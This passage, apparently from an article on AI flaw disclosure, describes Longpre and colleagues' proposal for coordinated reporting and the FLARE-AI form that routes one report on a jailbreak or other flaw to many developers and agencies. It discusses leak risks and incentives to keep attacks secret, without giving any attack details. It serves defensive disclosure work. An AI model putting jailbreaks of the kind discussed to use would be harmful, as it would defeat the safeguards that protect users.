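Conferences could introduce this declaration quickly because they already check papers for others. USENIX Security has the closest existing rule, which requires authors to explain why they are not sharing data or code. But like other conference rules, a declaration would not cover companies that put their attacks straight into products, unless their customers also asked for one.

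### Reporting once instead of many times

In 2025 Longpre and many of the same colleagues proposed a system for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI. It combined standard reports, disclosure programmes at developers that cover a wide range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. The disclosure programmes would be the largest concession for developers, who would give up some control over their critics. HackerOne's safe harbour now gives researchers a version of the legal protection, but only at companies that choose to adopt it.

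FLARE-AI (2026) is an attempt to build the third part. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and designed an online form.

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last one leads to guidance on where to report the material instead.
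2. The form then asks only for relevant details. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough report can run to 30.
3. FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard format that computers can read, and suggests who should get it.
4. The finder can download the report and do nothing more, or have it sent to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and flaw databases.

Existing reporting forms range from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Someone with a jailbreak that works on six companies' models has to fill in several forms, and will probably stop after one or two. FLARE-AI lets the finder send the same report to all the companies, so it doesn't rely on developers to pass reports on to their competitors.

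Sending a report to more companies also makes a leak more likely. FLARE-AI reduces the risk by not storing reports centrally and by letting finders choose who receives them. A small developer with poor security could still leak a report that describes an attack on everyone else's models, so finders of dangerous jailbreaks may be right to send the full details to only a few companies and a general warning to the others.

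FLARE-AI makes reporting an attack easier but not more profitable. A hobbyist who would have posted a jailbreak on social media may well use it. A company that earns money from an exclusive attack still has the same reason to stay silent, and a developer that receives a report can still ignore it. Several organizations have committed to accept reports from FLARE-AI, but Longpre and colleagues had only early feedback from test users when they described it. They left it to future work to determine whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.
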